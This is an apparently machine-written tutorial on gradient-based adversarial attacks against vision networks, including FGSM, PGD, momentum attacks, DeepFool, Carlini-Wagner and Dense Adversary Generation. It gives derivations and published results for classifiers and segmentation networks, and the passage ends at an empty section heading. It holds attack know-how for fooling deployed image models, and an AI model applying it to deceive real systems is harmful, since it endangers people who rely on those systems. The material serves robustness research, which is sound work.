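# Imperceptible gradient-based attacks on vision networks: classification, segmentation, pose estimation and edge detection

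## How an image gradient becomes an attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model fail. In computer vision, the input is an image, and the alteration, or perturbation, is a change to its pixel values. A network that correctly labels a photograph of a dog may label the altered copy an aeroplane, even when a person sees little or no difference between the two.

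In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues independently found an effective way to produce such inputs. They wrote the attacker's aim as a mathematical function and followed that function's gradient, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology describes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025). Image classifiers were an early target, but the method requires only a network that computes its output through differentiable steps. Researchers have since used it against networks for semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to each pixel; human pose estimation, which locates the body's joints; and edge detection, which identifies the pixels that lie on an outline.

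### From the weights to the pixels

A neural network is a chain of simple operations whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, engineers choose a loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct answer. Classifiers mostly use the cross-entropy loss, which for an image $x$ with true class $y$ is $-\log p(y|x)$, where $p(y|x)$ is the probability that the network assigns to the true class. A probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 1% gives 4.6. Training computes whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.

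Backpropagation computes those derivatives by applying the chain rule backwards from the loss, one layer at a time. Suppose layer $k$ uses weights $W_k$ to turn an input $h_{k-1}$ into an output $h_k$. Given the derivative of the loss with respect to $h_k$, the chain rule gives the derivatives with respect to $W_k$ and $h_{k-1}$. The training procedure uses the first to update the weights, and backpropagation uses the second to repeat the calculation in the layer below. An attacker also computes the derivative with respect to the image, $h_0$, which software normally skips because training does not change the image.

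The result is the input gradient, $\nabla_x J(x,y)$, which is the derivative of the loss $J$ with respect to each pixel value, with the weights held fixed. It has the same shape as the image. If the entry for a pixel's red value is 0.002, a small increase in that value raises the loss by 0.002 times the increase. Computing the whole gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much work as processing a single image during training.

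### Maximising the loss within a budget

With no limit on the change, the attacker could simply replace the picture. The usual limit is a budget ε, the largest change that the attacker may make to any single pixel value, and the attack then becomes an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\delta}\; J(x+\delta,\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_i|\le\epsilon\ \text{ for every pixel value } i.$$

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) puts the attacker's problem inside the training problem. The attacker picks a perturbation δ that makes the loss large, while the defender picks weights that keep the loss small even in the worst case. Some attacks instead look for the smallest change that causes an error. A budget on pixel values only approximates what people can see, which is an empirical question.

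Attack budgets cause a lot of confusion because they are given on two scales. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, while many networks take the same values rescaled to between 0 and 1, so a budget of 8 grey levels is the same as one of 8/255, or about 0.031. *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (Halmosi and Jelasity, 2023) sets the budget ε at 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale, a little under 8 grey levels.

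The maximisation has no exact solution for a deep network, but it has an easy approximation. Write $g_i$ for the entries of the input gradient. For a small perturbation, the first-order Taylor expansion of the loss is

$$J(x+\delta,\,y)\;\approx\;J(x,y)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

Only the sum depends on δ. Each of its terms involves one pixel value, and the budget restricts each pixel value separately, so the problem falls apart into thousands of trivial ones. Where $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is to raise the value by the full ε, and where $g_i$ is negative, to lower it by the full ε. That gives

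$$x^{\text{adv}} = x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big),$$

and the linearised loss rises by $\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived this step and named it the fast gradient sign method, FGSM.

The step depends only on the sign of each gradient entry, so a pixel value that barely influences the loss moves exactly as far as one that influences it strongly. This is because the budget limits the change to each pixel value separately. If it instead limited the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, the best step would be proportional to the gradient, and most of the change would go where the gradient is large.

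### Why a sign step differs from noise

An example with invented numbers shows how so small a change can matter. Classifiers often take images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, which makes 150,528 values. Let the mean absolute entry of the input gradient be 0.001 on the 0-to-1 scale, and let the budget be 8/255. Moving one typical value by the whole budget changes the loss by about 0.00003, which is nothing. The sign step moves all of them at once, each in the harmful direction, and the linearised loss rises by

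$$\tfrac{8}{255}\times 0.001\times 150{,}528\;\approx\;4.7 .$$

If the classifier started out 90% sure of the right class, a rise of 4.7 takes that probability below 1%.

Now let the attacker toss a coin for each value and add or subtract the same 8/255. The picture changes by just as much, value for value. But the harmful and helpful moves mostly cancel, so the expected change in the linearised loss is zero, and its standard deviation, if all the gradient entries have equal size, is

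$$\tfrac{8}{255}\times 0.001\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\;\approx\;0.012 .$$

A disturbance of that size changes the 90% to roughly 89% or 91%. The sign step is stronger by a factor of $\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 388.

The sign step's advantage over noise is largest when all gradient entries are equal. If 1% of the values carry the whole gradient, with entries of 0.1 each, the sign step still gains 4.7, but the standard deviation of the noise's effect rises to 0.12 and the advantage drops to a factor of about 39. Uneven gradients therefore narrow the gap, but they have to be very uneven to close it.

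Goodfellow and colleagues make the same calculation for a purely linear model with $n$ inputs and a mean absolute weight $m$. The sign step shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs while the change to each input stays fixed. They also point out that zero-mean noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed vector. The arithmetic does not explain why trained networks should have gradients large enough for the sum to matter.

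For some models, the linear estimate is exact. In two-class logistic regression, the sign step is the most damaging change the budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the sign step raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Their budget was a quarter of the range from black to white, or about 64 grey levels. A change that large would be obvious in a photograph, although people can still read the digits.

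### Many small steps

The loss of a deep network bends. A gradient computed at the original image describes the loss well nearby and less well at the far corner of the budget, which is where FGSM lands. The obvious remedy is to take shorter steps and compute the gradient again after each one. Projected gradient descent, PGD, does this:

1. Start from the image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
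2. Compute the input gradient at the current, already altered image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip every value that has left the budget back to its edge, and keep all values within the valid range for an image.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

In symbols,

$$x_{t+1}=\operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t,y))\big).$$

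The word "descent" is odd for a method that climbs. It comes from treating the attack as descent on the negative of the loss.

Under a budget of 8, a pixel with value 120 can range from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 125 and the step size is 2, a positive gradient moves it to 127. A second positive gradient would move it to 129, but clipping returns it to 128. If changes to other pixels then make this pixel's gradient negative, the next step moves it to 126. FGSM would have moved the pixel straight to 128 or 112 without recomputing the gradient.

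The step size and the number of rounds are matters of judgement. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced the iterative form with a step of one grey level and set the number of rounds at the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. At a budget of 8 that means ten rounds, two more than a value needs to reach the edge of the budget. They called the rule heuristic and wanted to keep the computation manageable. Other authors divide the budget by the number of rounds to get the step size, so no value can leave the budget and clipping to it is unnecessary.

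The names vary as well as the settings. I-FGSM, IGSM and "basic iterative method" all refer to repeated FGSM steps. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) uses "PGD" only for the version with a random start, whereas Halmosi and Jelasity use it for a version that starts at the unaltered image. Two results labelled PGD at the same budget may therefore come from attacks of quite different strength, and comparing them means little without knowing the number of steps.

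To test how close PGD comes to the true maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from as many as 100,000 random points around individual test images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). The runs ended far apart, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find much higher losses than PGD finds. The conjecture was reasonable, but both collections consist of tiny images, and no number of restarts can rule out a rare, isolated maximum. Results from segmentation also weaken it. Halmosi and Jelasity combined the output loss with an attack on the features inside the backbone, the part of a network that extracts features for the final layers. This combination also relies on gradients, yet on some networks it did far more damage than PGD. PGD is a serious test, but a network that withstands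 it may still fail against other gradient attacks.

A different weakness of the iterative method led to the momentum version. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, argue that plain iteration follows the loss of one network so greedily that it ends in a poor local maximum peculiar to that network. The resulting perturbation fools the network it came from and often fails on others. Their method, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total of past gradients and steps along the sign of the total:

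$$g_{t+1}=\mu\,g_t+\frac{\nabla_x J(x_t,y)}{\lVert\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\rVert_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=x_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

The factor μ sets how slowly old gradients fade, and with μ = 0 the method reduces to I-FGSM. Dividing by the sum of absolute entries matters only because the method keeps a running total. Gradients differ a lot in size from one round to the next, and without the division a single large one would dominate the total. The 2025 paper on adaptive matrices still presents FGSM, I-FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM as typical attacks of their kind.

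All of this describes an untargeted attack, which accepts any error. A targeted attack aims at one wrong output $y'$ of the attacker's choosing. It swaps $y$ for $y'$ in the loss and reverses the sign of the step, so that the image moves towards the chosen answer:

$$x_{t+1}=\operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_t-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t,y'))\big).$$

Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability for the image. They did so because ImageNet, the large photograph collection they used, has so many similar classes that an untargeted attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another. Targeted attacks tend to be harder, and Shah, Jain and colleagues (2019) give an intuitive explanation in *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation*. An untargeted attack can use any direction that raises the loss, while a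 targeted attack has to find a point within the budget where the loss for one particular answer is small.

Neither form comes with a guarantee. A higher loss makes an error more likely, and the network may still get the altered image right.

### Four tasks and their scores

The derivation applies to any network whose loss has a gradient, not only to classifiers. An attack on a segmentation network uses the same formulas as an attack on a classifier, with a different $J$. The tasks differ in the network's output, the loss used to train it and the score researchers use to evaluate it.

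| Task | Output | Common training loss | Common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | One probability per class for the whole image | Cross-entropy | Accuracy |
| Semantic segmentation | One probability per class for every pixel | Cross-entropy, averaged over pixels | mIoU |
| Human pose estimation | Coordinates of each joint, or one heatmap per joint | Error in the coordinates, or squared error or cross-entropy on the heatmaps | PCKh |
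| Edge detection | One edge probability for every pixel | Binary cross-entropy, weighted towards edge pixels | ODS F-score |

Segmentation and edge detection are dense prediction tasks, which require an output for every pixel. The usual score for segmentation, mean intersection over union (mIoU), is calculated by dividing the number of pixels in both the predicted and true regions of each class by the number in either, then averaging over the classes. If the network marks 60 pixels as road, the true road covers 80, and 50 pixels are in both, the union is 90 pixels and the score for road is 50/90, or about 0.56.

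Pose networks come in two designs. A direct regression network outputs the horizontal and vertical coordinates of each joint. A heatmap network outputs one map per joint and is trained to place a smooth bump at the joint's position, so the highest point of the map is the prediction. Both can be scored with PCKh, the share of joints whose predicted position lies within half a head size of the true one.

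In edge detection, the network gives each pixel a probability of lying on an edge, and the reference is a set of outlines that people have drawn. Few pixels in an image lie on edges, so the training loss commonly gives those pixels extra weight. To score the result, researchers turn the probabilities into a yes-or-no map with a threshold, then compute precision ($P$), the share of marked pixels that are true edges, and recall ($R$), the share of true edges that the map includes. The F-score is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$. The ODS ("optimal dataset scale") F-score uses the single threshold that works best across the whole dataset.

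None of the four scores provides a useful gradient for backpropagation. PCKh stays constant while a predicted wrist moves from 0.1 to 0.49 head sizes away from its true position, so the derivative is zero. At 0.5, the score jumps and has no derivative. Accuracy behaves the same way because it changes only when one class overtakes another, and mIoU and the F-score depend on similar yes-or-no decisions about pixels. The sign of a zero gradient is zero, so differentiating the score would give an attacker no direction to move in. Attackers therefore differentiate a training loss and hope that the score changes with it.

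In classification, that hope is well founded. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017) note in *Houdini* that theory has established how the usual classification losses relate to accuracy, but that the losses commonly used for more structured outputs, such as poses and segmentations, carry no known guarantee of this kind. For these outputs, one can at best expect the loss and the performance measure to be correlated. For example, an attack on a heatmap network could raise the squared error by adding faint false bumps all over a map without moving the highest peak, and PCKh would not change.

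Houdini, the method that gives the paper its title, is a loss built to stay close to the score. With $s(y)$ for the network's score of the true output, $s(\hat y)$ for its score of the output it actually predicts, and $\ell$ for the error measure that researchers report, it reads

$$\ell_H = P_{\gamma\sim N(0,1)}\big(s(y)-s(\hat y)<\gamma\big)\cdot \ell(\hat y,y).$$

The first factor is the probability that the margin between the two outputs is smaller than a random draw γ from a standard normal distribution. This probability varies smoothly with the network's output, so it has a gradient. The second factor is the real error. Because the probability cannot exceed 1, the product never exceeds the real error, and it approaches the real error as the network favours the wrong output more strongly. An attacker can use this loss in any of the gradient methods above. Its existence also makes the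 evidence on these tasks harder to interpret, because when an attack through the ordinary training loss barely changes the score, the network may be robust or the training loss may have been a poor guide for the attack.

### What the attacker has to know

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current edition of the NIST taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur. Poisoning attacks interfere with training, for instance by adding altered examples to the training data, while evasion attacks alter the input to a trained model without changing the model itself. FGSM and PGD are evasion attacks, which NIST counts as integrity violations because the system keeps working but makes wrong predictions that suit the attacker.

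The taxonomy also sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. White-box attacks assume full knowledge of the system. Black-box attacks assume little or none, beyond perhaps the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs, and gray-box attacks cover the range between. NIST's general definition of white-box knowledge includes the training data, so an attacker who has the model and all its parameters but not the data counts as gray-box. The definition in its chapter on evasion includes only the architecture and the parameters. Writers on gradient attacks generally follow the second usage, which fits the mathematics, since the input gradient depends on the weights, the loss and the image, not the training data. A white-box attack in this sense computes gradients on the network it is meant to fool.

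Few outsiders have such access to a commercial system, and NIST says that white-box attacks rely on very strong assumptions. These attacks are mainly used to test a system against the worst case and to check whether a proposed defence holds. An attacker without access can submit many slightly different inputs and use the outputs to estimate the gradient or the nearest point at which the answer changes. The attacker can also compute a perturbation on a substitute network and rely on transfer, the tendency of a perturbation made for one network to cause errors in another.

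Attacks also differ in the access to the image they require, which the labels white-box and black-box do not cover. FGSM and PGD need the particular picture in advance because they compute the gradient at that picture. A universal perturbation does not, because it is a single pattern that causes errors when added to most images. Shah and colleagues call an attack "doubly black-box" if it transfers such a pattern to an unseen network, so that the attacker needs neither the network nor the image. Most experiments also let the attacker give the network exact pixel values as a file. Kurakin and colleagues observed that all earlier work on neural networks had assumed this, and that an attacker cannot do it to a robot that sees through its own camera. They printed their altered images on an office printer and photographed them with a phone, and the network still misclassified a large fraction.

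## Attacks on image classifiers

The first gradient attack on deep image classifiers set no budget. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest perturbation $r$ that would make a classifier $f$ give an image $x$ a label $l$ of their choice:

$$\min_r \lVert r\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m .$$

Here $m$ is the number of pixel values and $\lVert r\rVert_2$ is the Euclidean or L2 length, the square root of the summed squared changes. The condition on the label has no useful gradient, so they replaced it with a loss for the chosen label and minimised $c\,|r|+\text{loss}(x+r,l)$. Increasing $c$ favours a shorter perturbation over reaching the new label. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose gradient-based optimiser, and searched over $c$ for the closest image that the network gave the chosen label.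 This procedure would find the true minimum if the loss were convex, but with a deep network it finds an approximation.

### The first experiments

Szegedy and colleagues report that the search succeeded on every image they tried, for every network they studied. One of the networks was AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, which labelled all the altered photographs in their illustration "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065. That is about 1.7 grey levels if they computed it as in their digit experiments, as the root-mean-square change per pixel value.

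A small network with two hidden layers of 100 units misclassified 1.64% of ordinary MNIST test digits. Adversarial perturbations with an average distortion of 0.058, about 15 grey levels, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. A control with random Gaussian noise showed that the network was not fragile to disturbance in general, as noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors and noise of 0.3 caused 5% errors.

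Three purely linear classifiers failed in the same way, so depth was not the cause either. The most robust of them required an average distortion of 0.14, but Szegedy and colleagues had regularized its weights so heavily that it misclassified 20% of unaltered test digits. They also tested the altered digits on networks other than the one attacked. Images made for a network with 200 units per layer caused a 20.3% error rate in the 100-unit network, which larger random noise had not affected.

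L-BFGS was slow, so Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search for the smallest change with a single, faster sign step. With a budget of a quarter of the pixel range, this step gave a linear classifier of all ten digits an error rate of 99.9%. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. Its average confidence in its mistakes was 97.6%, against 79.3% for the linear model. A convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of altered CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 0.1, but that budget applied to preprocessed images and does not convert directly into grey levels. For ImageNet they showed one photograph that GoogLeNet misclassified after a change of about one grey level per value, but a single example does not show how often such a step works.

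In a control experiment, a maxout network trained on digits with a random $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ added to each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of the FGSM images. Training on random noise of the same size gave almost no protection against perturbations chosen using the gradient.

Experiments on digits can use such large budgets because MNIST images are nearly black and white. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each value by more than half the range can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can succeed. Their own budget for digits was 0.3, or about 77 grey levels. At that budget, FGSM cut the accuracy of an undefended network from 99.2% to 6.4%.

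They focused mainly on PGD from random starting points. On digits they took 40 steps of 0.01, and on CIFAR-10 they took 7 or 20 steps of two grey levels within a budget of 8. The loss rose quickly and levelled off after a small number of steps. The final perturbations from different runs were nearly at right angles to one another, so a single image has many harmful directions. Some perturbations even had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image. FGSM could never find these, because it relies on a linear estimate of the loss, and under the linear estimate they would lower the loss.

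### The distance to the nearest boundary

A classifier's error rate under attack at a fixed perturbation budget depends heavily on the budget. Robustness can also be measured for each image, as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. For a linear classifier, this size has an exact formula.

Take two classes with scores $f_1(x)=w_1\cdot x+b_1$ and $f_2(x)=w_2\cdot x+b_2$, and suppose that class 1 wins by a margin $M=f_1(x)-f_2(x)>0$. Adding $r$ to the image changes the margin by $(w_1-w_2)\cdot r$. To reach the boundary, where the scores are equal, the attacker needs

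$$(w_1-w_2)\cdot r=-M .$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the left side is at most $\lVert w_1-w_2\rVert_2\,\lVert r\rVert_2$ in absolute value. No perturbation shorter than $M/\lVert w_1-w_2\rVert_2$ can therefore close the margin, and one that points straight along the weight difference does so at exactly that length:

$$r_*=-\frac{M}{\lVert w_1-w_2\rVert_2^2}\,(w_1-w_2),\qquad \lVert r_*\rVert_2=\frac{M}{\lVert w_1-w_2\rVert_2}.$$

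For example, if the margin is 3 and the weight difference has norm 6, the distance is 3/6 = 0.5. A change of that size, spread over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image, has a root-mean-square value of about a third of a grey level.

With more than two classes, the attacker computes this distance for every other class and takes the shortest. The nearest class is not always the one with the second-highest score. For example, a class whose score trails by 2, with a weight difference of norm 2, is at distance 1, which is twice as far as the class in the example above, even though that class trails by 3.

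Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, extended the formula to deep networks by applying it repeatedly. Their algorithm replaces each class score with its linear approximation at the current image, so gradients take the place of the weights. It then moves the image to the nearest boundary of this linear classifier and repeats from there until the label changes. Because this process tends to end on the boundary itself, they multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to cross it. The method is closely related to Newton's method for finding roots. It is greedy, and they state that it is not guaranteed to find the smallest possible perturbation.

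For GoogLeNet on ImageNet, DeepFool's average perturbation was 0.19% of the image's L2 length, while FGSM needed 4.7%, about 25 times as much. Part of this gap comes from how Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the attacks. They measured both by L2 length, which FGSM does not try to minimise, and gave FGSM one budget for all images, just large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. FGSM therefore changed images near the decision boundary much more than necessary. The comparison with L-BFGS is fairer because both methods minimise L2 length. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool and L-BFGS found perturbations of 2.3% and 2.4% of the image's length, but DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image and L-BFGS more than 50.

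The derivation also explains why classification is the simplest task to attack. A classifier makes one decision per image, so the attacker needs only one loss and succeeds once a single margin changes sign. A segmentation network makes a separate decision at every pixel, each with its own margin, and a perturbation that changes one decision may reinforce another.

### A better loss for the smallest change

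DeepFool accepts any wrong label. For a chosen target $t$, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went back to the formulation of Szegedy and colleagues and asked which loss should stand in for the condition on the label. They compared seven, and their attack uses the one that did best:

$$\min_\delta\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z(x+\delta)_i-Z(x+\delta)_t,\ 0\Big).$$

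The $Z$ values are the logits, the raw class scores before the network turns them into probabilities. The second term is the margin by which the highest other logit exceeds the target's. Once the target's logit reaches the highest other logit, this term is zero and the optimiser only reduces the size of the perturbation.

The choice of loss greatly affected the success rate. On MNIST with randomly chosen targets, the logit margin succeeded every time, with an average L2 distortion of 3.47, while the same margin computed on probabilities succeeded on only 44% of attempts. Carlini and Wagner attribute the failure of another probability-based loss to its gradient. Near the original image, the target's probability is almost zero and barely changes, so $c$ has to be about a million on average to get the search started. Closer to the boundary, the gradient grows exponentially, and the same $c$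 drives the search towards the target regardless of distance. The logits change almost linearly along the path, so one value of $c$ can work throughout.

In their table, cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, never failed, though it needed about a quarter more distortion than the logit margin. These results do not support their claim in the text that cross-entropy was the worst of the seven loss functions.

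To keep pixel values valid, they write each altered value as $\tfrac12(\tanh w+1)$, which lies between 0 and 1 for any $w$, and optimise $w$ instead of the pixel. To set $c$, they run 20 rounds of binary search, each with 10,000 gradient steps. They also round the result to whole grey levels, a step most earlier work had ignored. Rounding can undo an attack with perturbations this small, and when it does, they repair the attack by adjusting one pixel value at a time.

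"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tests an L2 attack on Inception v3, a convolutional network, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. The attack made the network misclassify all of them, with an average L2 distortion of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. In an image of 299 by 299 pixels, a distortion of 0.32 is equivalent to changing one in forty colour values by a single level on the 0–255 scale.

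They also built a version that limits the largest change to any value. Plain gradient descent on the largest change works badly because it penalises only that change and lets the others grow. Their version penalises every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold after each success. They compared it with sign-step attacks at the smallest budget that worked for each image. The entries are average budgets in grey levels, over successful attacks only, with the success rate in brackets.

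| Attack on Inception v3 | Any wrong class | Random target | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.0 (100%) | 1.5 (100%) | 2.6 (100%) |
| Repeated sign steps | 1.0 (100%) | 2.6 (99%) | 7.7 (98%) |
| FGSM | 1.0 (100%) | 16 (2%) | none (0%) |

The choice of method made no difference for untargeted attacks here, because all three methods needed a change of at most one grey level, the smallest an image file can record. The methods differ when the attacker wants a particular label, and FGSM then almost always fails. Carlini and Wagner say that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of one grey level, can produce any desired label. Their averages support this for some images and targets, but a random target took 1.5 grey levels on average and the least likely class took 2.6.

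These perturbations fool a classifier without drawing the target. Carlini and Wagner started from a completely black image and looked for the smallest change that would make a digit classifier label it as each digit. Viewers could recognise none of the digits in the resulting images, although several had been recognisable in an earlier experiment with a weaker attack.

The distance from an image to the closest adversarial example an attack finds is an upper limit on the network's robustness, because a better search might find a closer one. Carlini and Wagner accept long running times for that reason. Their attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, though none took more than a few minutes per image.

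### Undefended classifiers in 2026

The networks in these experiments are old. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, have since become common, as have networks such as CLIP that learn from very large collections of captioned images. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 42 pretrained networks, including ResNet, ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP models. They froze each network, trained a linear classifier on its features for 100 ImageNet classes, and ran PGD on 994 images.

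The perturbation budgets were tiny, with an L2 length of 0.25 in one evaluation and 0.375 grey levels per value in a second. Saving the picture as an ordinary image file would erase a perturbation of the second kind, because every value would round back to the original. These sizes were chosen so that a short attack would leave enough survivors in every part of the pool for comparison.

After a 10-step L2 attack, ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, still correctly classified 60.1% of the images it had originally classified correctly. After 200 steps, with the same limit on how much the image could change, this fell to 8.4%. Going from 10 to 200 steps lowered this share by at least 20 percentage points for 17 of the 42 networks, but by only 2 points for DINO ViT-S/16, a smaller transformer trained without labels. The share a network still classified correctly after 10 steps did not predict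 how much it would lose with more steps. The rank correlation between the two was −0.006, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation.

To find a better predictor, Huang and colleagues returned to the distance formula. They divide the margin by the largest drop that a linear approximation predicts within the budget, $\lambda=M/(\epsilon\lVert g\rVert_2)$, where $g$ is the gradient of the margin and ε the L2 budget. This is the linear distance to the boundary counted in budgets. Two corrections follow. The shortfall $\kappa$ is the part of the predicted drop that a single step fails to achieve, and the drift $\rho$ is the extra drop that PGD finds beyond the single step. The image survives if

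$$\lambda+\kappa-1-\rho>0 .$$

Suppose the boundary appears to be 1.6 budgets away and one step achieves 80% of the predicted drop, so $\kappa=0.2$. If ten steps of PGD produce a drift of 0.5, the sum is 0.3 and the image is still classified correctly. If 200 steps raise the drift to 0.9, the sum is −0.1 and the image is misclassified. Across the 42 networks, the median drift after ten steps had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the later collapse. Short attacks overestimate robustness most for networks whose margin bends most within the budget.

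It is still unclear whether newer architectures or larger training sets have made networks more robust. Huang and colleagues set out to predict collapse, and their networks differ in design, size and training data, so the effects of each can't be separated. A small drop in accuracy between 10 and 200 attack steps doesn't prove that a network is robust either, since it may already misclassify most images after ten steps. But the result for ViT-B/16 gives no sign of a large gain. Perturbations with an L2 length of 0.25 fooled it on more than 90% of images, while fooling Inception v3 in 2016 took an average length of 0.32. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different attacks and numbers of classes.

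Training on perturbed images makes a much clearer difference. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that a ConvNeXt-L trained this way classified 78.8% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs correctly, and 61.7% under a 100-step PGD attack. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 4 grey levels, more than ten times the 0.375 that Huang and colleagues allowed.

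## Attacks on semantic segmentation

A segmentation network classifies every pixel, so an attacker who wants to ruin its whole output has to change a very large number of decisions with one perturbation. A street scene of 1024 by 512 pixels involves 524,288 of them. Write $M_i$ for the margin of the true class at pixel $i$ and $g_i$ for the gradient of that margin with respect to the image. Under the linear approximation, the perturbation δ must satisfy

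$$g_i\cdot\delta<-M_i\ \text{ for every pixel } i,\qquad |\delta_j|\le\epsilon\ \text{ for every pixel value } j .$$

An attacker with only one condition to meet can set each colour value by the sign of a single gradient. In segmentation, the attacker must meet many conditions by changing the same values. The network computes each output from a wide neighbourhood of the image, so raising one colour value may lower the true class's score at one pixel and raise it at another. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes the space of perturbations as much smaller than in image classification. There are still three colour values for every decision, so the number of conditions alone does not make success impossible.

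A single gradient step is usually not enough to defeat a segmentation network. In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) attacked PSPNet, a widely used segmentation network, on PASCAL VOC, a collection of web photographs with 20 object classes and a background class. FGSM with a budget of 8 reduced its mIoU from 76.6% to 36.8%, while ten steps of PGD with the same budget reduced it to 5.2%. But in classification, a single sign step of about one grey level was enough to make Inception v3 mislabel photographs.

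There is a similar difference when the perturbation's Euclidean length is limited. A length of 0.25 was enough to fool the classifier ViT-B/16 on more than 90% of images. *CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) allowed about twice that length against DeepLabV3, another common segmentation network, which still had a mean pixel accuracy of 31% after 100 iterations of the paper's strongest attack. The comparison is rough because the networks and image sizes differ, but it is consistent with the idea that changing many decisions takes a larger perturbation than changing one.

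### Dense Adversary Generation

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, designed an attack around the separate pixel decisions. Their method, Dense Adversary Generation or DAG, works as follows:

1. Draw a random reassignment of the classes in which no class keeps its own name. Every dog pixel in an image might get the label "train", for example.
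2. Find the set $T_m$ of pixels that the network still classifies correctly in the current image $X_m$.
3. For each of these pixels, take the gradient of the wrong label's score minus the true label's score, and add the gradients together.
4. Rescale the sum so that its largest entry is half a grey level, and add it to the image.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no pixel is correct or 200 rounds have passed.

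With $l_i$ for the true label of pixel $i$, $l'_i$ for its wrong label and $f$ for the network's scores before it turns them into probabilities, steps 3 and 4 are

$$r_m=\sum_{i\in T_m}\big[\nabla f_{l'_i}(X_m,i)-\nabla f_{l_i}(X_m,i)\big],\qquad r'_m=\frac{0.5}{\lVert r_m\rVert_\infty}\,r_m ,$$

where $\lVert r_m\rVert_\infty$ is the largest absolute entry of $r_m$.

The chosen wrong labels only guide the search, and a pixel leaves the sum as soon as the network assigns it any wrong class. All the pixels of one object share a wrong label, so neighbouring pixels mostly push the search towards the same error, which probably makes it easier to misclassify them all at once.

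DAG differs from FGSM and PGD in two ways that affect comparisons. It keeps the relative sizes of the gradient entries instead of taking their signs, so most values move by less than half a grey level per round. It also sets no limit on the total change to a value. Fifty rounds could move one value by 25 grey levels, although in the example Xie and colleagues illustrate, every value changes by less than 10.

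DAG was tested on 736 PASCAL VOC images against two fully convolutional networks (FCNs), which are classifiers rebuilt to output a map of class scores. It reduced mIoU from 65.49% to 4.09% on FCN-VGG, which is built on the 16-layer VGG classifier, and from 48.04% to 3.98% on the network built on AlexNet. The attack took an average of 54 rounds on FCN-VGG and 32 on the AlexNet version. Fewer than 1% of images still had correctly classified target pixels when the attack reached its round limit.

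For simplicity, Xie and colleagues did not attack pixels whose true class was background, which may account for most of the mIoU that remained after the attack. A network with an overlap of 86% on background and zero on all 20 object classes would have an mIoU of 4.1%, almost exactly FCN-VGG's score.

As a control, they shuffled the rows and columns of each finished perturbation before adding it to the image. FCN-VGG then scored 65.47%, only 0.02 points below its result on unaltered images. Shuffling moves the changes without altering them, so the attack's damage comes from their arrangement.

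### Effort spent on pixels that are already wrong

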